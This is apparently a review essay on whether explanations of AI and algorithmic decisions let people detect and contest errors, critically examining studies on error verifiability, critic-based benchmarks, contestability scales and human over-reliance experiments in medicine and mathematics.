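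*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people took such disputes to courts, regulators or other formal bodies, and codes them by how much evidence the challengers obtained. Among the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had at least partial access to evidence, and in 1 of 11 when they had none. People who were given only a score, without the threshold or the factors behind it, did about as well as people who were given no explanation.

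The gap almost certainly reflects selection, as Stewart says, because strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed. His coding may also widen the gap. In borderline cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and as having none if their claim was vague. Specific claims are also easier to win. Stewart did all the coding himself, but he recoded 50 cases two weeks later and got nearly the same results.

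His cases also show that evidence is sometimes not enough. In all six disputes with online platforms, the challengers had full access but lost because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability. Evidence about a group of people can also work. In a case against iTutorGroup, a federal agency compared results across applicants and found that the hiring software filtered out people over 55. The case ended in a $365,000 settlement.

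### Enough evidence for a review

Huang and Grote require only a serious possibility of error to start a review. The theorems on explanations do not rule out such a possibility. They establish what a conflict with intuition proves, but a reviewer wants to know whether such conflicts are more common among wrong decisions than among right ones. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves accept that a nearby error may be a starting point for contesting a decision.

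Researchers who study disagreement between models already use it to decide when a person should be involved. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest giving an automatic diagnosis only when several models agree and sending the other cases to a doctor. In most of their tests, this made the automatic diagnoses more accurate and more stable, although fewer patients got one. Frohnapfel and colleagues want a person involved when the conflict ratio is high. They would give the ratio to the organisation that uses the system, while Freiesleben and colleagues want the person affected by the decision to have it.

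Suppose a reviewer uses counterfactuals to choose which refusals to reopen in the invented model with the single feature. If applicants are spread evenly, half of the model's refusals are correct (those up to 0.25) and half are wrong (those above 0.75). The reviewer reopens every refusal where someone within 0.1 would have got the loan, which covers applicants from 0.15 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 0.85. Half of the reopened refusals are wrong, the same proportion the reviewer would expect from picking files at random.

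The direction of the counterfactual perfectly separates the wrongly refused applicants from everyone else. The applicant at 0.20 learns that he would have got the loan with more of the feature, as anyone would expect. The applicant at 0.80 learns that she would have got it with less, which is true only of the wrongly refused applicants, and of all of them. This is an excellent reason to reopen her file, but it doesn't prove that her refusal was wrong, since another model might produce the same oddity by wrongly approving the person below her. Errors in real models don't follow such a clear pattern, so we can only find out how often such an oddity marks a wrong decision by counting cases.

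## Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this kind of counting for language models. It defines error verifiability as how well a justification lets a reader tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The justification is the reasoning or explanation that the user sees with the answer, excluding any hidden chain of thought. This test is less demanding than contestability because the reader only has to say whether the answer is right, without identifying what is wrong with it. But a reader who can't tell that an answer is wrong has no reason to object to it.

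### The balanced score

A rater, either a person or an AI model, sees a question and the tested model's answer and judges whether the answer is right. A rater also judges the same answer when it is shown with its justification. Let G be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let c₀ be 1 if the verdict without the justification was correct and 0 otherwise, and define cⱼ the same way for the verdict with the justification.

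G and c₀ divide the answers into four cells: wrong answers that the rater accepted without a justification, wrong answers that the rater rejected, right answers that the rater rejected, and right answers that the rater accepted. For each cell, Zhu and colleagues compute v, the share of verdicts that are correct once the rater has the justification, or E[cⱼ | G, c₀]. The score is the average of the four shares:

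v_bal = ¼ (v_wrong,accepted + v_wrong,rejected + v_right,rejected + v_right,accepted)

Sorting by c₀ separates answers that are easy to check from those that are hard to check. With equal weights, a rater can't do well just by trusting a model that is usually right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Without justifications, a rater accepts 4 of the 10 wrong answers and rejects 10 of the 90 right ones. The table shows what happens if justifications lead the rater to accept every answer, or if they have a more mixed effect.

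| Answer | Verdict without justification | Number | Correct verdicts if the rater accepts everything | Correct verdicts if the effect is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 4 | 0 (0.00) | 1 (0.25) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 6 | 0 (0.00) | 3 (0.50) |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 10 (1.00) | 8 (0.80) |
| Right | Accepted | 80 | 80 (1.00) | 76 (0.95) |
| All | | 100 | 90 | 88 |
| Balanced score | | | 0.50 | 0.625 |

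The rater who accepts everything is right 90 percent of the time but scores only 0.5, while the other rater is right less often but scores higher. Someone tossing a coin would also score 0.5.

A justification that changes no verdicts also scores 0.5, because the four shares are then 0, 1, 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means that justifications corrected mistaken verdicts at a higher rate than they reversed correct ones, with each cell counting equally. The score can exceed 0.5 even if the rater catches fewer errors. In the mixed case, the rater caught 6 of the 10 wrong answers without justifications and only 4 with them, but the score is 0.625, mainly because the rater dropped 8 mistaken rejections after seeing the justifications. Looking separately at the two cells of wrong answers shows whether justifications helped the rater find errors.

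### Students and AI raters

Zhu and colleagues needed far more verdicts than they could collect from people, so they ran a small study to see whether AI raters could replace human ones. They recruited 19 university students who had passed a short test of judging AI solutions. Each student judged solutions to 16 of 40 competition problems from MATH500, a standard set of mathematics questions. For 8 problems they saw only the answer, and for the other 8 they also saw the justification. The students had at most four minutes per problem, could not use scratch paper, and earned more for accurate judgments.

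They were right 83.6 percent of the time without justifications and 80.9 percent with them. Each condition had about 150 verdicts, so the gap is about four verdicts and could easily be chance. But the justifications did not produce a large improvement.

The AI raters were three small commercial models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When they saw an answer without its justification and had to give a verdict immediately, they were right 55.0 percent of the time. This rose to 85.0 percent when they could first write up to 256 tokens of reasoning, roughly 200 words. When they saw the justification but could not write any reasoning first, they were right 84.8 percent of the time.

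Zhu and colleagues take the jump from 55.0 to 84.8 percent as evidence that justifications help raters who start from a weak position. They probably do to some extent, but the choice of problems exaggerates the effect. The researchers used immediate AI verdicts on the bare answers to sort problems into four cells and picked ten for each, which practically guaranteed that about half of those verdicts would be wrong.

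Zhu and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the AI raters and the students, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.481 when the AI raters reasoned about the answer without its justification, and 0.501 when they saw both and gave an immediate verdict. Zhu and colleagues call this agreement high, though researchers usually describe a kappa of 0.5 as moderate. They used these two settings for everything that followed.

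### Training and model size

Zhu and colleagues tracked how the score changed during the training of two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, from the raw model to the released one. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Tulu's accuracy rose from 32.4 to 88.2 percent, and its score rose from 0.737 to 0.839. The score peaked at 0.854 after the model had learned from example answers but before preference optimisation, which trains a model towards responses that people or other models prefer.

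Zhu and colleagues describe verifiability as stagnant during training, but their full results look a little better than that. They tested each model on four sets of questions, and in all eight combinations the released version scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the raw one. However, almost all of the gain came from right answers, which raters became more willing to accept. On wrong answers, raters did about as well as before, or worse.

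Preference optimisation in particular made wrong answers harder to catch. Averaged over the two cells of wrong answers, the raters' accuracy fell at this stage by 2 to 8 percentage points in all eight combinations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes every response more fluent, including the wrong ones, which removes cues that a reader could have used to spot errors.

Preference optimisation also removed about half of Tulu's wrong answers on GSM8K, so another possibility is that the remaining ones were harder to spot regardless of their justifications. An experimenter could separate the two possibilities by giving raters two justifications for the same wrong answer, one from before this training and one from after.

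The same problem affects the comparison of seven models. The table gives results for MATH500 and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Model | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 score | MMLU accuracy | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.9% | 0.765 | 56.3% | 0.654 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 0.764 | 62.4% | 0.629 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 0.782 | 62.8% | 0.648 |
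| Qwen3 8B | 98.0% | 0.516 | 71.2% | 0.639 |
| Grok-4 | 78.7% | 0.765 | 71.6% | 0.539 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.3% | 0.833 | 77.1% | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0.567 | 83.3% | 0.563 |

Zhu and colleagues report that more accurate models tend to score lower on all five sets of questions. The trend is clear on MMLU and much weaker on MATH500, where Llama 4 Maverick has the highest score of all. The low MATH500 scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 are also based on very little data. DeepSeek-V3 answered 98.5 percent of the 200 questions correctly, so it got about three wrong, and those three make up half of its score.

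The MMLU results are harder to dismiss because every model got dozens of questions wrong. When raters had rejected a wrong answer from OLMo 2 before seeing its justification, they still rejected it 84.4 percent of the time afterward. For Grok-4 the figure was 19.8 percent, so after reading its justifications, raters accepted about four in five of the wrong answers they had initially rejected.

This is weaker evidence about model size than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues group Qwen3 with the frontier models even though the version they tested has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the small models. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

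### Rewriting the justification

Zhu and colleagues then tried to raise the score by rewriting the justifications without changing the answers. In three versions they changed only the style, using numbered steps, a formal professional tone, or simpler and shorter text.

The study also tested reflect-and-rephrase, in which a model reads the original response alongside several other responses to the same question, notes where they conflict, and rewrites the justification so that the doubtful steps are visible. For factual questions, the study added oracle-rephrase. A small model lists the claims in the justification, a stronger one (Claude Sonnet 4.5) checks each claim, and the small model inserts a note wherever a claim is false or impossible to verify.

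The table shows the smallest and largest change in score across three small models.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional style | −0.003 to +0.028 | −0.040 to −0.015 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Numbered steps | −0.010 to +0.030 | −0.047 to −0.017 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Simpler text | −0.017 to +0.020 | −0.080 to −0.058 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
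| Comparison with other responses | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.027 to +0.083 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Outside fact-checking | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Restyling lowered every score on GSM8K and had small effects elsewhere. Comparison with other responses helped in mathematics, mostly by making wrong answers easier to catch. The one drawback was with Llama 3.1 on MATH500, where raters caught about 11 percentage points more of the wrong answers in both cells but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

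Comparison did not consistently help with factual questions, and it made matters worse for two of the three models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models tend to get confidently wrong. If all the alternative responses share a misconception, comparing them reveals no disagreement, and a reader may take the agreement as confirmation.

Hedging did not help much either. Zhu and colleagues ranked responses by three measures of the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If the model's confidence had tracked its errors, hedging only some of the responses should have worked best. In most cases, hedging all of them or none worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02. Picking one of five responses by length, number of steps or confidence didn't reliably raise the score either.

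The successful methods all added information that was not in the original justification. With outside fact-checking, for instance, raters caught 50.9 percent of the wrong MMLU answers from Llama 3.1 that they had accepted on the answer alone, up from 29.3 percent. But the fact-checker is a stronger model than the raters, and its notes identify which claims are false. It is not very surprising that raters can use a good second opinion. The rewritten justification is more useful to a critic but less faithful to how the model reached its answer, because the fact-checker's notes played no part in producing that answer.

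### Weaknesses of the design

AI raters produced all of these scores, and the student study is the only evidence that AI raters resemble people. That study covered only mathematics, so it doesn't support the factual results. AI raters may also tend to accept wrong answers, which could partly explain a low score on those answers. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the three best small AI judges it tested had accepted a wrong answer in roughly 60 to 65 percent of their errors.

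The rater in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments could reason about the bare answer but had to give an immediate verdict once the justification appeared. It might therefore have missed errors because it had no room to think, rather than because the justification was persuasive. In the student study, AI raters that could reason about the justification were right 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for immediate verdicts. Zhu and colleagues chose immediate verdicts because they matched the students slightly better, but the small difference in kappa (0.501 against 0.488) is a weak reason to give up six points of accuracy.

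Weighting missed errors and false alarms equally is a reasonable default, but the right weights depend on the stakes. The score can also be used only when every question has a known right answer, so it suits mathematics problems but not most loan decisions.

The main task asked raters only for a yes or no, which doesn't give a ground for objecting. A rater who rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason, or by luck, got full credit, even though an objection made to a reviewer for that reason would fail. The test the students had to pass before the study was stricter, since it asked them to identify the faulty step.

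Grading reasons is harder than grading verdicts, unless the experimenter knows exactly where the error is. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that people and AI models agreed closely about whether a model had produced the right number, with kappas between 0.854 and 0.932. But independent raters did not reproduce the original labels for why particular answers had failed. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) addresses this by planting a known error. An AI judge gets credit for its reasoning only if it names that error, not if it merely says the other answer is better or points to a different flaw.

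### Critiques that carry their own evidence

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare AI models on mathematics too difficult for people to check from beginning to end. An answer counts as correct if no critic can show that it is wrong. A critic has to supply a witness, which is evidence that someone can check by looking at only a small part of the answer.

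A counterexample is the clearest kind of witness. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) writes a claim as H(x) ⟹ P(x), meaning that P is true whenever the conditions H hold. A counterexample is an x for which H holds and P does not. In the refused-loan example, someone who gets a loan with a debt of 12 and an income of 40 is a counterexample to the chatbot's supposed limit of 11, and checking it takes one calculation.

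In Marro and colleagues' notation, a verifier V with a limited budget B of time and effort computes

Check_V(w; q, a, B) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

for a witness w against an answer a to a question q. A critic can claim that the answer contains an error, that the question itself is defective, or that the answer is too obscure to check. For a charge of obscurity, the witness is a specific gap, such as a major step without a justification or a symbol that nobody defined. If the verifier upholds the charge, the answer fails even though it may be right.

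A rule against obscurity would be useful against many of the explanations people receive. The lender's vague letter about the applicant's debts would fail immediately because it contains no figures, whereas it does badly in a test of error verifiability only if readers misjudge the decision. The rule would give lenders a reason to be specific.

Marro and colleagues tried their method on eight models, the newest from late 2025. Each model wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it. A question counted only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived criticism from all the others. The models then examined 1,819 answers to their own questions, accepted 1,201 and criticised 618. A panel of AI judges unanimously upheld 566 of the critiques and rejected 10. Nearly all the rest went to people with a master's degree or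 a doctorate.

The judges could also choose finer labels. If an answer was wrong but the critic had misdiagnosed the problem, they rejected the critique, whereas a yes-or-no test would have given the critic full credit. They also rejected complaints that were true but trivial. But a critic who mixed true and false charges could still win by finding one real error. That rule makes sense for testing the answer, but it is too lenient for testing whether an explanation leads to good objections, because a false charge takes a reviewer's time even alongside a true one.

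Checking was slow. The human judges spent about 90 hours and ruled on 186 claims, including those from trial runs, so each claim seems to have taken about half an hour. A critique is also useful only if the judge checks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that an AI critic improved a weaker judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. In the other two, the judge tended to treat the critic's claims as testimony instead of verifying them.

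Even weak models made fairly reliable critics. Judged against a stronger model's verdicts, critics were right 88 to 96 percent of the time, although the same models' own answers were right 16 to 99 percent of the time. Critics still missed some errors. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had proved wrong. In 160 of the 3,779 pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one of them must be wrong. Most of the contradictions involved weaker models, but the count misses errors that strong models share, because two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

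Their method ranks models, but one could adapt it to compare explanations by fixing a set of wrong answers, giving critics different explanations of each, and counting how many critiques the verifier upholds. This would work best where critics can point to a specific error, such as a false entry in a credit file or a bad step in a proof. If the wrong answer is a judgement that someone seems unsuited to a job, critics may have nothing specific to point to.

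### Rating the whole system

Catarina Moreira and colleagues proposed the Contestability Assessment Scale in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*. An organisation fills in a questionnaire about eight properties of its AI system. The scale divides the points for each property by the maximum, multiplies by a weight, and adds up the results to give a score between 0 and 1.

| Property | Weight |
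|---|---|
| Explainability of the model | 0.30 |
| Who may contest a decision | 0.12 |
| Record-keeping | 0.12 |
| Safeguards | 0.12 |
| Whether the system changes in response to challenges | 0.10 |
| Audits | 0.10 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations, as users rate it | 0.07 |

The questionnaire covers things that no test of explanations can detect, such as deadlines for appeals, fees, languages and protection from retaliation.

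But the scale hardly measures whether anyone can find an error. One of the ten items under ease of contesting covers whether the company supplies the information needed for a successful challenge, and it counts for 0.007 of the total. The type of model has the largest weight. The lender in the loan example would get the full 0.30 for its simple formula if it explained the formula at all, even if its letters never mentioned debt. The user ratings cover things like whether people found the explanations easy to understand.

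In one worked case, a hospital's system for reading chest X-rays scores 0.551 although patients have no way to contest its diagnoses. It gets the full 0.12 for safeguards that the paper describes as minimal, because the questionnaire allows only "none" or "present". In another, a bank's credit-scoring system has a stated score of 0.44, but the figures for its eight properties add up to 0.513. With the easiest of the proposed improvements, they add up to 0.801, not the stated 0.62. These slips are easy to correct. A bigger problem is that nobody has shown that people overturn more wrong decisions when a system scores higher. Until someone does, the scale is best used as a checklist.

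### What a fuller measure would record

Suppose a lender has identical files on two applicants, each showing a debt of 12, and refuses both with the same letter. One applicant really owes 12, but the other owes 7. A good letter leads the applicant who owes 7 to contest the decision and say why, while the applicant who owes 12 does not contest it. An experimenter can create many such pairs, test several kinds of letter, and compare the results with what people do when they get no explanation.

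Testing on matched pairs exposes critics that object to everything. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open models on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. The models saw one note at a time. Random guessing gets both notes in a pair right 25 percent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse on average. The worst flagged 94.2 percent of the faulty notes but cleared only 7.2 percent of the correct ones. On one of the four test sets, the three models with the highest F1 scores, a common measure of detection, were the three worst on pairs. These models were fairly small. GPT-5 mini, a stronger commercial model, got 42.3 percent of the pairs right on the only set it was tested on.

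On that same test set, when a model flagged both notes in a pair, it quoted the faulty sentence in the faulty note 69 percent of the time on average. In 38 percent of such pairs, it also quoted the corresponding sentence in the correct note and called it an error. In a test of AI judges that check answers against source documents, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) similarly found that judges who flagged an error cited a passage the experimenters had altered in 94.0 to 98.5 percent of cases. A model can therefore find the right passage without knowing what is wrong there, so a measure should record both.

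For each decision, the experimenter would record whether the critic objected, which entry or step the objection pointed to, what reason and evidence the critic gave, whether an independent reviewer upheld that reason, and how long the process took. The experimenter would then calculate the share of wrong decisions in which critics found the error, the share in which they also located it, and the share in which they also gave valid grounds for the objection. The experimenter would also calculate the share of correct decisions that critics challenged.

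Here are invented results for 50 pairs of applicants. Half the applicants receive a letter that lists the recorded debt. The other half, in a separate run of the experiment, receive a letter that only invites them to appeal.

| | Letter listing the debt | Letter inviting an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals challenged | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Challenges that point to the debt | 36 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
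| Valid grounds, with evidence | 32 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Right refusals challenged | 4 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Average time per applicant | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

The invitation to appeal looks better when judged by errors found, and it takes applicants less time. But a clerk would have to open 86 files to find usable grounds in 9 of them, while the letter that lists the debt leads to 44 challenges, 32 of them with valid grounds.

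Combining these figures into one score with fixed weights would be a mistake, because their relative importance depends on how long a review takes. If a review takes a minute, the lender can handle many false challenges, and the 45 errors found may matter most. Whether challenges have valid grounds matters much more when each review takes half an hour of an expert's time, as it did for the disputed mathematics.

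Time is the easiest of these to record, and it helps show who could use an explanation. Zhu and colleagues' software logged how long each student spent on each verdict, but they report only the average length of a whole session, 27 minutes. If students had reached the same accuracy in half the time with justifications, the justifications would still have been useful. If they had taken twice as long, the small drop in accuracy would look worse. An auditor may be happy to spend an hour on an explanation that reliably exposes a serious error, but someone who has just been denied a loan and has a job to go to probably won't be.

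## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors with explanations

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept an AI's answer only if it makes the answer easier to verify. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it reaches the exit. A list of the features that most influenced a credit decision usually does not, because a reader can accept every item and still not know whether the applicant would repay. Unlike most readers, the applicant in the loan example can compare a figure in the lender's explanation with her own papers.

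If Fok and Weld are right, explanations should reduce over-reliance (accepting an AI's output when it is wrong) only when people can check the output. Otherwise, an explanation can still make an answer more convincing, so that people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Earlier experiments found signs of this. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2024 that language models help people check facts except when the models are convincingly wrong.

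Average accuracy is a poor measure of over-reliance when the AI is mostly right. The results of the recent experiments look quite different when cases where the AI was right are separated from cases where it was wrong.

### People who cannot check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose participants who would struggle to check the AI's answers. They showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a $3 fee.

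Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the model's raw reasoning trace, a short summary of the trace, a second model's explanation of why the answer was right, or that second model's arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
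| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

People shown reasoning traces were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people shown two-sided arguments, and both groups judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly. The table therefore doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments made people better at this. The traces led people to accept more right answers but didn't change how many wrong ones they accepted.

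What the two-sided arguments may have done, and the traces did not, is help people reject wrong answers. But the evidence for this is thin. The results section contains no significance tests, so a rough check has to do. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, which gives the difference between 54.2 and 46.9 percent a standard error of

√(0.542 × 0.458 / 100 + 0.469 × 0.531 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points. The difference itself is 7.3 points. If the arguments had no effect at all, chance would still produce a gap of at least one standard error about a third of the time, and the true uncertainty may be larger because each person supplied four of the judgments. The rise in right answers accepted with traces, at 14.6 points, is a little over two standard errors and so is on firmer ground.

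The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3 percent for people who saw only the answer and between 40.9 and 43.9 percent for the groups with explanations. By this measure, traces and one-sided explanations reduced false trust compared with no explanation, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction that they increased it.

Suppose, optimistically, that the effect of two-sided arguments is real and would carry over to an AI that is right 90 percent of the time. Of 1,000 answers, 100 would be wrong. People who saw the two-sided arguments would reject 53 of the wrong answers and 291 of the right ones. With reasoning traces, they would reject 46 wrong answers and 225 right ones, and with the answer alone, 46 wrong and 356 right. People would therefore catch seven more errors with the two-sided arguments than with the traces, but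 they would also make 66 more mistaken objections. That tradeoff could make sense in medicine but may not for routine refunds.

Two-sided explanations can also cast doubt on an answer without providing grounds for an objection. One problem asked for the value of an integral, and R1's answer was right. The second model still had to give reasons why the answer might be wrong, and its reasons were that someone could misapply the symmetry rule or forget a factor of one half. A student might make these mistakes, but the explanation did not attribute them to R1. A reader who rejected the answer for these reasons would have no error to point out to a reviewer.

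Participants found the raw traces the least helpful format for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They called 56.5 percent of the traces helpful, compared with 83.0 percent of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time and judged its correctness accurately 55.8 percent of the time. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6 percent of the time and judged its correctness accurately 66.7 percent of the time. Most of the answers behind the unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a fairly useful warning, which people would lose if the model learned to tidy up its traces.

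A badly argued case can convince people, but writing an explanation in a more persuasive style does not necessarily make it more effective. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67 to 76 percent of the time. Three of the four groups for each task also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

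The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. The neutral ones significantly increased how often people followed the AI, and the extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off. Marusich and colleagues had preregistered these comparisons. In an unplanned analysis, they looked separately at right and wrong predictions and found that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants learned after every decision whether they had chosen correctly, so they had some opportunity to notice the AI's mistakes. But nobody can verify from a student's age and study habits that he will pass, even with a fluent paragraph about those habits.

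*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) found the clearest harm from explanations of wrong answers. In the study, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right about 10 photographs and wrong about 2. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the regions that mattered most to the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows the change in their accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

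| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. This pattern would fit if explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging it. When the AI was wrong, written explanations hurt more than the prediction alone, a difference that was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035).

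Written explanations still helped more on average, with a gain of 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have lost 3.9 points with written explanations and 3.0 with the prediction alone. A company that tests its explanations with an accurate model could therefore choose the format that does the most harm when the model is wrong.

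One of the misleading explanations complicates Fok and Weld's thesis. The AI had classified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that one half did not match the other. People could see in the photograph that the mole was uneven, but not whether the unevenness meant cancer. An explanation can include details that readers can check without making the conclusion any easier to check, and confirming those details may even make the conclusion more convincing.

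### Whether expertise protects people

The same study tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account of the study from the lead author's department, describes the physicians' expertise as a firewall.

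Physicians probably are harder to mislead, but this result is weak evidence for it. On their own, they named the right disease first only 11.5 percent of the time, so their accuracy could hardly fall. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a photograph anyway loses no accuracy by switching to the AI's wrong diagnosis. Their accuracy would therefore have looked stable even if many of them had adopted the AI's errors.

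Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task's difficulty. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that experience matters. But the measure partly reflects knowledge, because someone who knows less dermatology will get fewer of the cases the AI gets wrong right, even if she ignores the AI completely.

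Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), an article from MIT's news office, that the physicians did best when they saw only a prediction. They gained 8.1 points more from predictions alone than from predictions with a written explanation, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268).

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), reached a much more favourable result with specialists. In their experiment, 101 American radiologists each typed diagnoses for 20 real cases, using a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The other three groups received GPT-4's advice as either a short answer giving one diagnosis with little or no justification, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with comments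 on each, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step arguments were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those given short answers (p = 0.040), and 9.7 points more accurate than those given ranked lists (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to step-by-step reasoning helping doctors recognise when the AI is wrong and overrule it. If so, explanations can help a critic find and contest an AI's errors.

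Their data on how often radiologists adopted the AI's diagnosis make this doubtful. The table gives ranges because the results varied with whether the accompanying text was itself accurate.

| Format | AI's diagnosis right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% of cases | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list (first choice) | 65% | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
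| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step arguments from the AI followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw short answers with hardly any explanation. They caught many more errors than the group that saw ranked lists. Their advantage over the short-answer group must have come mainly from cases where the AI was right.

Some of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. If about nine in ten radiologists followed the additional right diagnosis, that one case could have added up to 4.5 points. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, and the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group (p = 0.016). The advantage was no longer significant when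 they looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, but that comparison uses fewer cases and so is less likely to detect a real effect.

The study still counts in favour of explanations, because the step-by-step group took slightly more of the right advice without becoming more vulnerable to wrong advice. Lay people looking at moles got the same benefit but made many more errors. The result also does not depend on a bonus for accuracy, since the radiologists received none. However, with only 23 or 24 people in each group, a few unusually good radiologists could have made a noticeable difference.

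Showing people ranked alternatives may not make them more critical of an AI's answer. Radiologists followed a wrong first choice on a ranked list far more often than they followed a wrong short answer, even though the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing from it.

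The lists may also have increased over-reliance because they supported only the AI's first choice. In the published example, the AI calls that choice the best fit and then explains why each of the others is less likely. Palod and colleagues' two-sided format included a case against the AI's own answer, which may be why it seemed to reduce over-reliance. Similarly, if a lender told an applicant why she had not qualified for four other loans, the information would not help her dispute the refusal.

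### Whether people find the flaw

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked people to point to the faulty step instead of only judging the answer. They took problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly and presented the solutions in six formats, including a plain chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. They then planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

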